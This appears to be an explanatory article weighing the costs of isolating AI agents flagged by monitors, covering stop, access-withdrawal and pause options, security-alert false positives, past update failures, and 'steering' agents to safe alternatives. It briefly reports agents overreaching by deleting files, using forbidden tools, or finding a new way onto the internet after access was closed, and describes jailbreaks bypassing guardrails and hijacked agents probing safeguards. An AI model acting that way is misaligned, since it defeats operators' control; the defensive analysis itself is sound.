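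In a **full stop**, the software ends the agent's process and revokes its credentials. Six hundred accounts now exist in both databases. If the shop reopened now, a customer's change of address might reach only one copy. The agent had tracked its progress in its context, which is gone, so staff need 90 minutes to compare the databases, and a new agent needs another ten to take over.

**Withdrawal of write access.** The agent keeps its context but can't delete the other 600 originals, because that requires write access. It may fill its context with failed attempts or look for another way into the database. Once it has write access again, it needs 15 minutes to check and finish the batch. If the alarm had been genuine, the agent could have kept reading customer data during the review.

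To pause the agent with its state saved, the software lets it finish its batch, then stops its model output and tool calls and saves its context and list of completed batches. After the review, the agent takes two minutes to check that nothing has changed, then continues. A compromised agent would have up to a minute to do more harm before the pause. Freezing it immediately would prevent that, but an unfinished database operation might then block other services.

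The next table lists the assumed loss each measure would avert if the agent were compromised. The last column gives the probability of compromise above which the measure is better than doing nothing.

| Measure | Delay | Cost if healthy | Loss averted if compromised | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 130 minutes | $2,600 | $50,000 | 4.9% |
| Withdraw write access | 45 minutes | $900 | $30,000 | 2.9% |
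| Pause with saved state | 32 minutes | $640 | $49,000 | 1.3% |

An alarm with a precision of 4% would justify a pause but not a full stop. The table leaves out staff time, which would make a full stop even harder to justify.

Pausing a healthy agent loses little work only if the operator has arranged for its progress to be saved outside its context. A stop at a random moment destroys, on average, half the work done between two saves, which is 30 minutes of work for an agent that saves every hour and half a minute for one that saves after every one-minute batch.

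Databases offer some protection because they can treat a group of changes as a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. If each batch were deleted in a single transaction, the old database would restore the 400 deleted originals after a full stop. But the copies would remain in the new database, so 1,000 accounts, rather than 600, would exist in both.

A security specialist in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommends credentials that expire after a set time, which are a milder safeguard. But if they expire in the middle of a batch, the effect is the same as withdrawing write access at that moment.

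### What security analysts mean by a false positive

Wrongly isolating a healthy instance also takes up 30 minutes of the reviewer's time. Security operations centres, the teams that watch company networks for attacks, have long had to decide which alarms are worth investigating. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres, five in the UK, one in Bulgaria and one in India.

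The survey asked participants whether they agreed with ten statements. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. The interviews lasted about an hour each. The researchers sorted the transcripts by theme, starting from a prepared list and adding themes as they came up. They found no new themes after the 19th interview.

The 99% in the title is one analyst's description of the alarms, not a measured rate. Survey participants' figures varied widely. One participant reported one real threat per 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 legitimate alerts per 200.

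The analysts also used "false positive" for both false alarms, where no security event has taken place, and benign triggers, where the tool has correctly found what it was looking for but there is a legitimate reason for it. In one benign trigger, a tool kept reporting outdated versions of Java that many companies still use. Another alarm went off whenever a customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, because "drop table" is also a command for deleting data. The analysts couldn't switch that rule off, since it might catch a real attack. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that benign triggers account for most of what analysts call false positives.

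The kettle recall would be a benign trigger for the retailer's monitor. Opening 4,000 customer records really is unusual, so a more accurate measurement wouldn't remove the alarm, but giving the monitor information about the recall could. One team in the study investigated a surge of strange network traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. If a monitor isolates agents automatically, a benign trigger stops a healthy agent just as a false alarm does, so both count towards the monitor's false-positive rate.

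Alahmadi and colleagues also describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US chain Target. Before the theft, Target's security staff had disabled a function in their detection tool that could have deleted the malware automatically. The tool raised an alarm about the malware, but the staff who received the escalated alarm ignored it. The researchers say most centres want to avoid automated decisions that could disrupt business, because frequent false positives have made them distrust their tools.

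The study can't show how often monitors of AI agents raise false alarms, or what harm those alarms do. It deals mainly with conventional network security, and only two survey participants used machine-learning tools. The researchers recorded opinions and didn't measure error rates or how long reviews took. They recruited participants through senior contacts, mostly at European security companies, and warn against generalising from the results. Some of the analysts had no authority to disconnect anything, so their experience is weak evidence about wrong isolations.

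In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million actual alerts from one centre over four years, or about 79,000 a day. If each alert took a minute to review, one day's alerts would take about 160 people working eight hours.

### One faulty update on many machines

Two failures in ordinary computing show what can happen when a safeguard affects many systems at once. They are only analogies, because neither involved isolating an AI agent.

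On 21 April 2010 the security company McAfee released an update to the file that its antivirus software uses to recognise malware. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a US government alert, reports that the software then identified svchost.exe, a valid Windows file, as malicious on computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3. There was some reason to suspect the file, because malware often injects itself into its process, which many legitimate programs also use (Krebs on Security, 2010).

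The software quarantined the file, which sent computers into a restart loop, as Microsoft (2010) warned. Early estimates of the number affected started at 30,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs*. McAfee removed the update from its corporate download servers, but that didn't repair the computers that had already installed it.

ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix* reproduces the repair instructions. McAfee's tool first suppressed the false detection, then restored the file from a copy on the computer or from quarantine. Without the first step, the software might have quarantined the restored file again. After the file was restored, the computer had to restart. SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* describes an administrator who automated a repair for all the computers on a network. The repair mostly worked, but in a few cases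 files were still missing.

An average false-positive rate doesn't show how likely many agents are to stop at once. If each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance per day of being falsely isolated, one agent a day stops on average. If the errors are independent, five or more agents stop on only about one day in 270, and a few spare agents can take over. If every error comes from a faulty update to the shared monitor, all 1,000 agents stop together about once every 1,000 days on average. The false-positive rate is the same, but no spare agents are left. A crash of a fail-closed monitor would also stop every agent.

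An operator can limit the damage by installing each monitor update on ten agents first. For a while, the other 990 lack the update and any new attack patterns it contains. The operator also needs a way to repair an isolated agent without the access the agent has just lost.

### The danger of the restart

An outage at OpenAI on 4 March shows how releasing a safeguard can do damage. According to OpenAI (2026), a circuit breaker had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computing capacity to models, while other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the circuit breaker was released, all the queued changes took effect at once.

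Several inference engines went out of service at once. Requests slowed down or failed for about 30 minutes, until engineers reassigned capacity by hand. OpenAI doesn't explain why the circuit breaker paused the scheduling, so the case doesn't show that the pause itself was a mistake.

A fleet of agents could fail in a similar way after a wrong isolation. Say the retailer's agents receive 100 requests a minute and can handle at most 120. If isolation pauses them for 30 minutes, 3,000 requests build up. Once restarted, the agents can reduce this backlog by only 20 requests a minute, so the delays last another 150 minutes, making three hours in total.

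Some of the waiting requests will also be out of date. If staff have refunded customers by hand in the meantime, agents that work through the queue without checking will refund them again. Each agent should check the current state before it acts on an old request.

OpenAI plans safeguards to prevent queued actions from running in large batches after a long pause. The retailer could likewise restart its agents a few at a time, but the backlog would take longer to clear. The retailer would have to prioritize urgent requests or let staff handle some of them.

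### Steering an agent to a safe alternative

An operator can avoid many of these costs by blocking only the dangerous action and offering the agent another way to do its task. The security company Check Point calls this "agentic steering". According to the Finnish news site ETN, the method compares every planned action with the original task, allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and tries to suggest a safe alternative.

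In Check Point's own experiments, steering prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did without a safeguard. ETN doesn't describe the tasks or attacks, or give protection or completion rates, so readers can't tell how much steering reduced task completion. Check Point sells security products and therefore has an interest in the result. ETN also notes that the experiments took place in a research environment and didn't test a commercial product.

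University researchers obtained a similar result with software that tracks how data moves between an agent's tools and checks each movement against a set of policies (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026, *Environment Steering*). If an action violates a policy, the software gives the agent feedback specific to the situation. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with open-ended tasks, agents with this safeguard completed more tasks than agents without a defence, and no attack succeeded against the protected agents. The researchers were testing their own method, and the result covers only the attacks in the benchmark.

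A safeguard can increase the number of completed tasks. *ToolSafe* (2026), which also gives agents feedback instead of ending the task, suggests this may be because a prompt injection can distract an agent from its work and feedback can bring it back. Steering may help even when the detector misses the attack. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), attacks bypassed a safeguard called RoboGuard 82% of the time but led to a hazard only 24% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to RoboGuard's replanning, which can still steer the agent away from physical harm.

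### Overreaching and hijacked agents

Check Point recommends steering for agents that pursue their task too aggressively, for example by deleting files or using a forbidden tool when they meet an obstacle. It considers this behavior much more common than hijacking by an attacker. In the gift claim, the retailer's agent might try to open the buyer's full record just to confirm the purchase date. The software could block this and offer a tool that returns only the date.

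That doesn't work as well for a hijacked agent, because the safe alternative doesn't serve the attacker's goal. The agent may try another route, and it learns something about the safeguard from every refusal. *ToolSafe* found that feedback makes an agent's output more varied, which helps a healthy agent find a safe solution but might also help a hijacked one find a gap in the safeguard.

A hijacked agent can also do harm without making a forbidden tool call. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a guard that checks tool calls. The guard reduced the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%. But when the harm was in the reply text, attacks on customer-service and travel agents still succeeded in 30.2% of episodes, compared with 41% without the guard. Check Point advises stopping a hijacked agent immediately and automatically.

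When the alarm goes off, an operator often can't tell a hijacked agent from one that isn't. The agent's response to steering can provide further evidence. Suppose that 90% of agents that aren't hijacked accept a safe alternative, but only 30% of hijacked ones do. Hijacked agents are then seven times as likely to reject it (70% against 10%), so a rejection would raise the probability of hijacking from, say, 4% to about 23%. The retailer could therefore offer an alternative once and stop the agent if it persists, but it shouldn't give the agent a second chance to make an irreversible payment.

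An agent's persistence can justify stopping it even when no attacker is involved. ETN's example of overreach is the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents found a new way onto the internet after OpenAI closed the old one. Once the agents were inside another company's systems, offering them a safe alternative would have been a weak response.

### Figures that are missing

The benchmarks measure completed tasks, but an operator also needs to know how often a monitor isolates healthy agents in daily use and what each mistake costs:

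daily cost = healthy runs × false-positive rate × average cost per false isolation

With 10,000 healthy runs a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and an average cost of $50 per false positive, the retailer would lose $500 a day. If the rate were 1% and each false positive cost $640, as in the paused migration, it would lose $64,000 a day.

Neither AI developers nor security vendors appear to have published both figures for a deployed system. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes several products that can suspend an agent, withdraw its tools or take it offline. One of these products can do so automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold. The article doesn't report how often any of them stop healthy agents. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* advises companies to weigh safety against continuity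 of service, but without these figures companies can only guess how much isolation would disrupt service.

An operator could estimate the false-positive rate by running the monitor for a month without letting it isolate anything, then reviewing which agents it would have isolated. Any compromised agents would keep running during the trial unless staff stopped them. The operator could estimate the disruption from a false alarm by isolating healthy agents in a copy of the system and noting the delay, the repeated work and the records that need repair. The copy would need realistic connections to other services, or the test would miss failures involving those connections.

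Check Point warns that users can learn to avoid a safeguard that interrupts work too readily, and neither test would show whether this happens. The operator would have to observe real use after false isolations, for example by counting how many tasks employees move to agents without a monitor. An attacker could deliberately increase that number by provoking false alarms.
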